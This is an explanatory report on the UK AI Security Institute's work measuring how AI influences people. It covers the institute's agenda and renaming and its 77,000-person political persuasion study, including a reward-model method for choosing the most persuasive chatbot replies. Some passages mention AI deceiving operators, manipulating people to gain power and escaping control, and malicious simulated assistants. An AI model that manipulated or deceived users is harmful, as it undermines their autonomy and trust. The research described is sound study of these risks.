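# Persuasion and societal-impact research at the UK AI Security Institute

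## What is the UK AI Security Institute, and how does it define influence on people?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems for dangers to the public and to national security. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Most of its work examines whether AI can help people carry out cyber-attacks, misuse biology and chemistry or commit crimes, and whether AI systems could escape human control. It also studies how AI affects the people who talk to it, in experiments that have so far involved nearly 100,000 participants.

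The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its life. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that ministers would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre. At the end of November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on a web page whose footer still placed the institute in DSIT. Either the transfer was unfinished or nobody had updated the site.

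About 200 people work at the AI Security Institute, according to *Director AISI*, its job advertisement of June 2026. Its funding is £66 million a year, according to its "About" page. The American counterpart gets about one-eighth as much, the Associated Press reported in a story that WSOC-TV ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Funding matters for research on influencing people because experiments on thousands of people cost far more than automated tests.

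The institute's basic tool is the model evaluation. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot, and an evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do, or will do when asked. Each evaluation has a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. For example, the institute's cyber-attack team describes more than 80 automated evaluations in *Our Research Agenda*, with tasks that range in difficulty up to roughly the level of a human expert. The institute tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, both before and after companies release them.

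In its agenda, the institute says its research is meant for policymakers in Britain and allied governments, the people who write international standards, and AI companies, which can fix the weaknesses it tells them about. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The passages he quoted were about losing control of AI, not about persuasion. The institute's relationship with the companies looks cooperative. In the press release that followed, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister "asked" them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

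### What counts as influence

Human influence is one of six risk areas in the institute's research agenda, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience. The clearest definition comes from *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk to AI safety researchers by Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute. She counts it as influence when an AI system convinces a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

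The word "otherwise" is central to this definition. Someone who supports a tax after talking to a chatbot about it might have come to support it anyway. Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the chatbot, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Much of the methodology described later in this section is designed to work around that problem.

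The definition is also broad, covering influence whether or not it is harmful or truthful. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting has influenced that person, and so has one that talks a pensioner into a fraudulent investment, so measuring influence is not the same as measuring harm. Gausen's reasons for studying influence do concern harm. She points to reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief, though she grants that researchers' understanding of the causal links is "still quite immature". Feeling also has a less settled place than belief and action. In *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, a job advertisement from July 2026, the institute describes the same field as influence on what people "believe, decide, and do", a phrase that leaves out feeling.

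Gausen splits influence into three capabilities of a model:

- **Persuasion** is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions.
- **Deception** is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user.
- **Relationship-seeking** is producing outputs that encourage users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

These three terms describe different kinds of things. Persuasion is defined by its effect, so it occurs only if someone's mind or actions change. Relationship-seeking describes only the model's behaviour, and whether the user grows attached is a separate question. Deception must be "deliberate", which is hard to establish because researchers can see a false statement in a transcript but have to infer any strategy behind it. Under this definition, a chatbot that changes someone's mind with false claims has persuaded them but not necessarily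 deceived them.

In practice the three mix, as Gausen says. A system might use a falsehood to persuade a user, or use the rapport and personal details it has gained over weeks to make a better-targeted argument.

Gausen's list differs slightly from the one in the AI Security Institute's research agenda. The agenda groups persuasion, deception and manipulation as overt influence, and lists one-sided emotional bonds with AI separately. It also includes imperceptible influence, where a system steers people for commercial or political ends without their noticing. This category has no obvious place in Gausen's scheme, since it is hard to say that a system has "convinced" somebody who never noticed it making a case. Her scheme is still the more useful one for understanding the institute's experiments, most of which fall neatly under one of her headings.

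### Five ways of measuring it

Gausen arranges the available methods in a rough order of complexity and cost.

The simplest test is a refusal benchmark, which counts how often a model turns down a fixed list of requests that it should refuse. The institute has used this method in its work on crime. Its researchers wrote a set of requests for criminal help, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a larger set. They put these to a range of models and had another language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A benchmark for influence could do the same with requests such as drafting messages that frighten an elderly man into moving his savings. The test is quick, and anyone can repeat it on each new model. But it measures only willingness, so a model could comply every time with messages that would fool nobody.

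Another method uses automated conversations, in which one AI system plays the human and talks to the model under test for several turns. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) used this method to study benign and deliberately malicious AI assistants as they advised human-like simulated users on eight decisions of varying complexity and stakes. Researchers can watch manipulative behaviour appear over the course of a conversation, which they can't do with the single question and answer of a refusal benchmark, but they see it only with simulated users, not real people.

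In red teaming, human experts attack a model with whatever methods they can think of. The institute already does this for cyber-attacks, using teams of cyber and AI specialists. It calls this expert probing, and uses it because automated tests often miss the full extent of what a model can do in skilled hands. A red team for influence could try to draw out the most manipulative behaviour a model is capable of. Because the team would look for the worst case, we would learn little from it about how often ordinary users encounter that behaviour.

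The fourth method, monitoring usage data, means analysing logs of real conversations after release. The logs cover people with real problems, in larger numbers than any laboratory could recruit, but they lack a comparison group. If the heaviest users of a companion chatbot turn out to be lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may seek out chatbots, and the logs would look much the same either way. The logs also end when the user closes the window, so they can show a promise to donate but not whether the user donated.

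The last and most expensive method is the randomised controlled trial, in which real people talk to AI systems under conditions that the researchers set. Gausen and her team regard it as the "gold standard" for measuring how influence affects behaviour and psychology.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

Most evaluations in the field are of the two automated kinds. Gausen acknowledges that they produce useful evidence about what a model can do and that laboratories can run them regularly, but she objects that they cover only one side of the conversation.

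An argument for raising the retirement age has no fixed score for persuasiveness, unlike a program in a coding benchmark, which passes or fails its tests no matter who asked for it. Gausen gives three reasons. Influence depends on the user, because people differ in how easily they are persuaded and in what they already thought before the conversation. It depends on the length of the interaction, because influence can build up over repeated exposure. It also depends on context, because how a company deploys a system affects how serious the influence is. An automated test can show that a reply contains a persuasive-looking argument, but not how far that argument would move a particular reader.

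A cheap test with simulated users only has to rank models in the same order as a trial would, not reproduce a human mind. If it did that reliably, the institute could rely on simulation and run occasional trials to check the ranking. This seems right, but the institute would need trials to find out whether the rankings agree.

Gausen's argument also applies to trials, because each trial's result is specific to its participants, length and setting. Accordingly, in its summary of its largest persuasion experiment, the AI Security Institute claims only that conversational AI can persuade "under controlled conditions". Researchers can vary some of these conditions, such as exposure, within an experiment, but context is harder to bring into a laboratory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied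 both how much contact people had with an AI over a month and how strongly the AI sought a relationship.

### How a trial works, with invented numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for free bus travel for teenagers. Every figure in this example is made up.

Researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign each of them to one of two groups. Five hundred talk to a chatbot that argues for free travel. The other 500, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then rates the policy from 0 to 100. The persuasion group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points.

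Random assignment lets researchers describe a difference between the groups' views as an effect of the conversation. Regular bus passengers, parents of teenagers and people who distrust chatbots will land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as will people with traits the researchers never thought to ask about. The conversation is then the only systematic difference between the groups. Nobody can see what the persuaded people would have thought without the chatbot, but the control group gives a good estimate of it on average.

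Asking the same people before and after the conversation is not enough to measure the chatbot's effect, because their views may also change for other reasons. Suppose both groups averaged 48 at the start, and the persuasion group then rose by 10 points. The control group, which talked about cooking, rose by 2, perhaps because a bus strike was in the news. The persuasion group would have gained those 2 points anyway, so the chatbot accounts for 8 of its 10.

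The choice of control group also determines what the gap measures. If the control group had read a leaflet in favour of free travel, the gap would show how much more persuasive a conversation is than a leaflet, and it would probably be smaller.

The precision of the 8-point difference depends on the number of participants. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 25 points, then with 500 people in each group the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 5 to 11 points. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 5 points and the range would be about −2 to 18, which includes no effect. A study that compares many models needs hundreds of people for each, and the differences between models are likely to be smaller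 than the difference between a chatbot and nothing, which is why the institute's persuasion study needed 77,000 participants.

An average change of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. Percentage points also differ from percentages. If 40% of the control group signed a petition and 44% of the persuasion group did, the effect is 4 percentage points, or a 10% increase in signatures, and a headline writer could use either number.

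The last safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated public plan before collecting any data. The plan fixes their main question, the number of participants and the method of analysis. If the bus researchers had asked about 20 different policies and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, each question would still have a 1 in 20 chance of showing an effect by the usual standard of statistical significance. If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers could then publish that result and leave out the other questions. With a preregistered plan, anyone can check which of the 20 they had said they would report.

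## How did effects on people and society join weapons and cyber-attacks on the institute's agenda?

The British government counted effects on people and society among the risks of advanced AI in October 2023, the month before it launched the institute. These effects have stayed on the agenda since, but the topics they cover have changed considerably. Bias was prominent at first but was gone within two years. Persuasion was listed under different headings before it got its own. Emotional attachment to chatbots first appeared as a single example in a passage about AI systems escaping human control.

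### Persuasion without a fixed place

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, grouped the risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. All three included influence on people.

Under societal harms, officials described AI systems that mislead people without anyone intending it, such as a chatbot that nudges a user towards harmful actions because of a design flaw. Under misuse, they included deliberate disinformation and warned that AI systems running personalised campaigns could learn from millions of interactions and might become better than humans at manipulation. Under loss of control, they described manipulation as one of the abilities an AI system could use to gain power for itself. Officials cited a companion chatbot, built on the language model GPT-3, that quickly won the trust of its users, one of whom claimed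 to be "happily retired from human relationships". They also cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model. In a later survey, participants agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.

The headings differ mainly in whether the blame lies with nobody in particular, a hostile person or the AI system itself. A chatbot that talks someone out of a vaccination may do so because of a design flaw, on a propagandist's instructions or in pursuit of its own goal. An experiment that measured how far the person's view moved would give the same number in each case. Researchers can therefore measure persuasion before anyone settles what kind of risk it is. The overlap also helps to explain why officials kept moving persuasion from one heading to another.

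In November 2023 ministers published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which replaced the term "societal harms" with "societal impacts". An impact can be good or bad, so the new term suited researchers who wanted to measure an effect on people before judging it. The paper listed manipulation and persuasion under societal impacts, along with psychological effects, privacy, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. It also listed human persuasion under dual-use capabilities, next to cyber-crime and weapons, because hostile people could exploit it. It put the ability to deceive human operators under loss of control.

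Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, also said the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

### From bias to beliefs

On 5 February 2024 Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that Chris Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead the societal work. He noted that Summerfield had started working with the AI company DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Hogarth had announced Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director the previous October, but he now wrote that she would collaborate with the institute in other ways, partly so that she could concentrate on her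 own projects.

Four days later, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (UK AISI, 2024) set out four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Misuse covered chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Societal impacts covered the direct effects of AI on individuals and society, including how much interacting with AI systems affects people and what people use them for at work and in private. The institute put persuasion under autonomous systems rather than societal impacts, listing the ability to "persuade or deceive humans". Hogarth's earlier version of the list had mentioned only deception.

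The institute published a test for bias as an example of its societal work. Its researchers generated profiles of imaginary teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities. They checked whether a language model's career advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career based on what it had learned during the relationship. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. It recommended becoming a historian 4% of the time if the parents were affluent and 74% if they were less affluent.

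No teenagers took part in the career test, so the researchers learned what the model would recommend but had to assume that somebody might follow the advice and earn less. The institute seems to have seen this weakness, because it announced that it wanted to ground such tests in realistic user behaviour. It would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on how people feel and on what they know and believe. It was also drawing up procedures for ethics and data protection in research on human participants. The institute's later experiments look much more like this plan than like the career test.

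In May 2024, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced the institute's first published test results, from an exercise in April on publicly available models. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards, so societal impacts was the only one of February's four areas without a result. Hogarth did announce a new programme to increase "societal resilience". He reasoned that many risks come from how people deploy a model in a particular setting, and that testing the model alone will miss them.

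By October the institute's description of societal impacts had become more specific and more alarming. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* included psychological risks under that heading, "such as the extent to which people's beliefs can be manipulated", and whether AI gives safe and beneficial advice. Eight months earlier the institute had only proposed to find out how interacting with AI affects people. The societal impacts team had also taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation", and the description no longer mentioned bias.

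A month later, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* named three concerns that the institute wanted to measure: that people might use AI for cyber-attacks, that AI might resist human control, and that somebody might use it "to persuade and manipulate populations". This list went further than what governments had agreed at the AI summit in Seoul that May. There, the UK and its partners had accepted that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. By the institute's account, the capabilities named in the negotiated text were helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight.

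### The renaming

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department wrote in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. These claims are consistent only if bias had never been a significant part of the work.

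Ten days later Kyle (2025) repeated the case to Parliament in *AI Security Institute*, saying the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that oversees science and technology, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

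Critics objected to what the institute was giving up. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". He feared that the government would leave a range of harms unaddressed after promising to tackle them through the institute, and that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other. If government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, he said, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

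The department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The reply is consistent with the founding paper on one point, since ministers had not mentioned freedom of speech there among the effects to investigate, but the department was wrong about bias. Ministers had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination in 2023, in a box titled "Evaluation priorities", and the institute had used a bias test to illustrate its societal work a year before the renaming.

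The weaker claim that the institute had let its work on bias lapse by 2025 would probably have been accurate, since neither the results published in May 2024 nor the October description of the team's work mentioned bias. Kyle came close to saying this when he told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias.

He also said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination. He also cited the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models for bias before release, so Birtwistle's concern that a gap would open was reasonable.

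Kyle did not mention persuasion or emotional reliance in these statements, even among his examples of serious risks, but he did not rule them out. His promise to protect people from those who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life" could easily cover political manipulation.

In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, linked the change to a growing tendency to treat technology as a form of national power. The group also suggested that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". It expected the institute to limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. This was plausible because the ministers' examples all involve criminals or attackers, but it was only partly right.

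### Two headings in place of one

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published a research agenda that lists human influence and societal resilience as separate risk areas. The February 2024 definition of societal impacts had already covered both. The question of how interacting with AI affects people became part of human influence, and what people use AI for became part of societal resilience.

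The two areas also differ in method. Human influence researchers mostly run laboratory studies on individuals, while societal resilience researchers plan to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI. The institute called societal resilience a new activity for 2025, although Hogarth had announced a programme under that name a year earlier. Criminal misuse, which the societal impacts team had been examining in October 2024, became a separate risk area.

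After it was renamed, the institute justified its work on influence as a matter of security. It wrote that AI systems that manipulate people on a large scale could cause "large-scale social instability". It also planned to apply what it learned about influence to other threats, such as the use of deception to get into computer systems. The institute had used similar language before the renaming, when it wrote about social destabilisation and manipulated populations in the autumn of 2024. To that extent, Kyle was right that the work would not change.

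Emotional attachment also stayed on the agenda, although the Center for AI Policy had predicted otherwise. The institute said it was concerned that one-sided bonds with chatbots leave users open to social or emotional manipulation. This follows the 2023 discussion paper, which used companion chatbots as an example of how AI could come to manipulate people. That reasoning does less to explain why a security body should care about users who become lonelier without being manipulated. But the institute also planned to study whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers improves or harms people's wellbeing, a question that applies even when nobody intends harm.

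The institute dropped bias from its agenda. The large-scale risks it lists under societal resilience include overreliance on AI, unstable markets, unreliable outputs that affect health, disruption to jobs, the use of AI in critical infrastructure and the mass circulation of AI-generated content.

The institute did not give all six listed areas equal weight. Elsewhere in the agenda, it named cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of the most serious emerging risks, but not influence or resilience.

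The field's name has continued to vary. In December 2025 the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, a summary of two years of testing. The report returned to the old heading, "Societal Impacts", for its section on persuasion and emotional dependence, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials called the same field "human influence" and listed it alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The institute included early signs of effects on society among the report's headline findings, citing growing use of AI to research political issues and for emotional support.

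The 2025 agenda is still the fullest account of the institute's priorities. In 2026, effects on people and society came up mostly in partnerships with companies. In February the institute announced work with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the "security and societal implications" of voice AI. An agreement with Microsoft followed in May. The institute said it covered societal resilience research as well as tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

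The planned move to the Cabinet Office and the extra funding promised in October concern the institute as a whole, so they do not show whether research on influence has become a higher or lower priority.

### How much of the published testing is about people?

The UK AI Security Institute has published much less about effects on people and society than about weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous systems, though the gap has narrowed since its first results in May 2024. By November of that year it had evaluated 16 models, and it listed "impacts on society" among the subjects of its test suites, but it did not say how many of the 16 had taken those tests. In a summary on its website from around the start of 2025, the institute described its model evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards, and mentioned societal resilience only as a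 separate line of research.

Posts on the institute's website give another rough measure. The institute published three under the label of human influence between September 2024 and December 2025, on whether AI should behave like a person, whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and how AI models persuade. In the spring of 2026, posts a few weeks apart covered the cyber capabilities of one new OpenAI model, the growth rate of cyber capabilities generally, and the difficulty of overseeing AI systems. Posts are a poor unit because an evaluation of one model counts the same as the 77,000-person persuasion study, which appeared in the journal *Science*. The institute still featured that study on its home page in 2026, next to a comparison of the cyber skills of open and closed models.

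Secrecy distorts the count in the other direction. The institute does not publish material that is sensitive for national security, and its 2025 agenda withheld all details of its work on dual-use science, which covers biology and chemistry. Studies of persuasion contain little that an attacker could use, so the institute can publish them in full. The true imbalance is therefore probably larger than the published one.

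Slow testing also seems a likely reason why the institute's societal research comes out mainly as separate studies, though the institute did not give it as one. In its October 2024 post, the institute described three tiers of testing, from light to intensive. Automated tests take a few days to run and one to two weeks to check and report. The most intensive tier, which can include studies with human participants, takes several weeks. It added that human studies are too slow to cover every area of concern. A company about to release a model may give testers very little time, which is enough for a set of hacking problems but rarely for recruiting thousands of people to argue with a chatbot.

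### Why the subject was there in the first place

The best-documented explanation is the framing of the Bletchley summit. In February 2024 the institute said that its test areas came from the summit's discussion paper and that it had narrowed them after talking to industry and academics. (It misstated the paper's headings as misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems.) It also said that the leading AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing for harmful capabilities, in domains that included "national security and societal impacts". Societal effects were therefore part of the arrangement with the companies before the institute had a team to study them.

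Staff expertise explains the direction of this work better than why the institute took it up, since ministers had listed persuasion and psychological effects three months before Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment. The institute acknowledged that it had started with risks for which it could build skills in-house or find partners, and Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, was a natural choice to lead experiments on belief. Bias faded from the institute's descriptions of its work within months of his arrival, which suggests he may have influenced the agenda. But the institute announced its focus on psychological and epistemic effects in the same week as his appointment. He may have shaped that plan before he formally started, or the institute may have hired him to carry out a plan it already had. These documents don't show which.

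Elections are a weaker explanation for the institute's interest in influence. The discussion paper included a warning about falling public trust in elections, and both Britain and the United States voted in 2024. But the institute did not mention elections in its statements of October and November 2024, before and after the American vote. Its post about voters and chatbots came out in September 2025, more than a year after the British election. Elections may well have given researchers a good subject for an experiment, but the institute did not present them as its reason for studying influence.

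Public concern about chatbots is the hardest influence to assess. In the founding paper, ministers mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions. The institute later surveyed more than a thousand people in the UK and found that most wanted AI not to express emotions and to disclose that it is not human. So officials knew that people were uneasy, but Kyle appealed to public expectations in 2025 to justify a narrower remit, and the institute cited the risk of manipulation to explain its interest in attachment to chatbots. Worry about lonely or vulnerable users may have helped to keep the topic on the agenda after the renaming, but nobody at the institute gave that as the reason in these documents.

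## What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Some of the researchers who tested chatbots that argue back at the AI Security Institute had earlier tested a simpler case, in which people read a single message written by a language model. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and tested them on 25,982 people. Models had kept improving at many other tasks as they grew larger, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would also keep getting more persuasive.

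Returns to model size diminished sharply, and the frontier models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic. Once a model does this reliably, it has little room to improve in this respect, so the researchers expected further growth in size to add little to the persuasiveness of single messages.

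The institute's 77,000-person experiment tested chatbots, which, unlike written messages, can answer a reader's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined how a chatbot's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the person affect its ability to change political opinions. The team came from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and Summerfield was one of its two senior authors. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published a revised version that December. A few figures changed between the two, and those below are from the *Science* version except where noted.

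### One participant's route through the experiment

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The total of 76,977 counts people again each time they took part. Based on account numbers, 42,357 different people joined at least one study. The university's press release, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, wrongly gives 76,977 as the number of adults. Repeat participation doesn't undermine the random assignment, though people who have argued with a chatbot in an earlier study may react differently from newcomers.

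A participant recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, first passes a short writing test, reads a consent form warning that they may talk to an AI model, and gives details such as their age and gender. The software then assigns them an issue at random, such as public sector pay. They rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three statements of one position on the issue, and write a few words about why they hold their view.

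The study randomly assigns the participant either to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, or to a conversation with an AI model. If she talks to a model, the study also randomizes which model it is, whether it has extra training in persuasion, whether it receives information about her, and which of eight persuasion strategies its instructions contain. The model's task is to persuade her of a stance that the researchers chose in advance. She must stay for two turns to be paid and can continue for up to ten. Participants earned nothing extra for staying longer, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards she rates the same three statements again, explains any change of mind, answers questions about the conversation and reads a debrief.

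Participants could be assigned any of 707 stances. The researchers took ten from YouGov opinion polls, choosing issues with moderate support so opinions could move in either direction. They used a list of YouGov topics and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to produce the other 697, with equal numbers of liberal and conservative stances. With so many issues, the results can't depend on one topic that happens to be easy to argue.

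Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and the rate varied slightly between conditions. Even small differences can bias the results. For example, if people who hate being lectured leave the pushiest chatbot, it will look more persuasive than it is. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held.

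### A conversation against a written message

In the first study, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and conversations with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. In the third study, GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, wrote the message. That message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved it by 3.60 points more, an improvement of 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues put GPT-4o's improvement at 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. They may have calculated the percentage from a different baseline, but the gain is large on either figure.

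The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, because most people can read 200 words in about a minute, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The chatbot's advantage may come partly from responding to the particular doubts a person raises and partly from presenting more argument. A long article might have reduced the difference.

A month after the first study, the researchers asked participants about the same issue again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Measured against the control group at the same date, the effect fell from 8.80 points to 3.17 for the first round of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 for the second. This is a substantial result for a nine-minute chat, as most of what people read about politics in an ordinary week probably has a smaller lasting effect.

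The written message's effect lasted better, however. After a month it had fallen from 6.05 points to 3.00, while conversation's lead over it had shrunk from 2.94 points to about 0.1. These later estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 2.1 to 4.2 points for conversation and 1.5 to 4.5 for the message, so the study could have missed a real difference of a point or so. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues were right to claim only that conversation has the larger *immediate* effect. A political campaign that cares about opinions on polling day might do nearly as well with leaflets, and it is much easier to get people to read a leaflet than to talk to a chatbot.

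### Model size

Size here means the amount of computation that went into a model's initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. Training the largest took more than 10,000 times as much computation as training the smallest. They gave many of the open models, whose files anyone can download, the same further training in general conversation with 100,000 example dialogues, so size was the main difference between those models. Companies had already given their own products further training, and they keep the details secret.

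The table shows nine of the results. The first five models come from the first study and received the uniform training. The other four are commercial models from the third study.

| Model | Training computation, relative to the smallest model | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 23 | 5.4 |
| Llama 8B | 100 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 405B | 5,100 | 8.7 |
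| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | about 5,300 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | about 5,300 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 29,000 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 64,000 | 9.1 |

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion, with a 95% range of 1.07 to 2.13. For the models with uniform training, the gain was 1.83 points. For the companies' own models it was 0.32, with a range from a loss of 1.18 to a gain of 1.85, so the experiment found no reliable link between computation and persuasion among them. The researchers had preregistered only the first of these three calculations.

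Returns to scale diminish, because each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. The researchers took the current frontier to be 10.6 points, and their formula predicts about 12.2 points for a model with ten times the computation and about 13.8 for one with a hundred times. Size still seemed to help more in conversation than in the 2024 study of single messages, perhaps because a chatbot has many more chances over seven turns to lose track of the discussion or miss a point.

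The two versions of GPT-4o are the best evidence that something besides size matters. Outsiders believe they are the same size, but OpenAI post-trained the later one differently. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive when the researchers pooled all the conditions in the third study, and about 3.1 points in the versions shown in the table. A hundredfold increase in computation would add an estimated 3.19 points, so OpenAI's changes to post-training had roughly the same effect within about seven months. Nobody outside the company knows what the changes were, or whether OpenAI noticed that they made the model more persuasive.

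The size estimates for commercial models are rough. Most came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3 were among the most capable models available in May 2025, but developers have released newer ones since, so the figures for individual models are now of historical interest. The finding about post-training has probably aged better, because it concerns how companies improve a model of a given size.

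### Training a model to persuade

The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed in GPT-4o, so they also ran their own post-training explicitly for persuasion. They tried two methods in the second study.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a set of examples. The researchers trained Meta's open Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. The gain was 0.26 points, which is too small to tell from zero. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the person was easy to persuade, even if the chatbot said nothing worth copying.

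The second method relied on a reward model, a separate AI system that judges replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first study. They knew each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to look at a dialogue up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would prove. This copy became the reward model, and it never talked to participants itself.
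3. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted several possible replies to the participant's latest message, 12 in the second study and 20 in the third.
4. The reward model scored every draft. The participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the chatbot drafted a new batch.

This process improves a chatbot's replies by generating several drafts and having a good judge choose one, without training the chatbot itself. If the scores of its possible replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts will on average score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The gain is larger when the drafts differ more, and if a chatbot writes nearly the same reply every time, the best of 20 is hardly better than the first.

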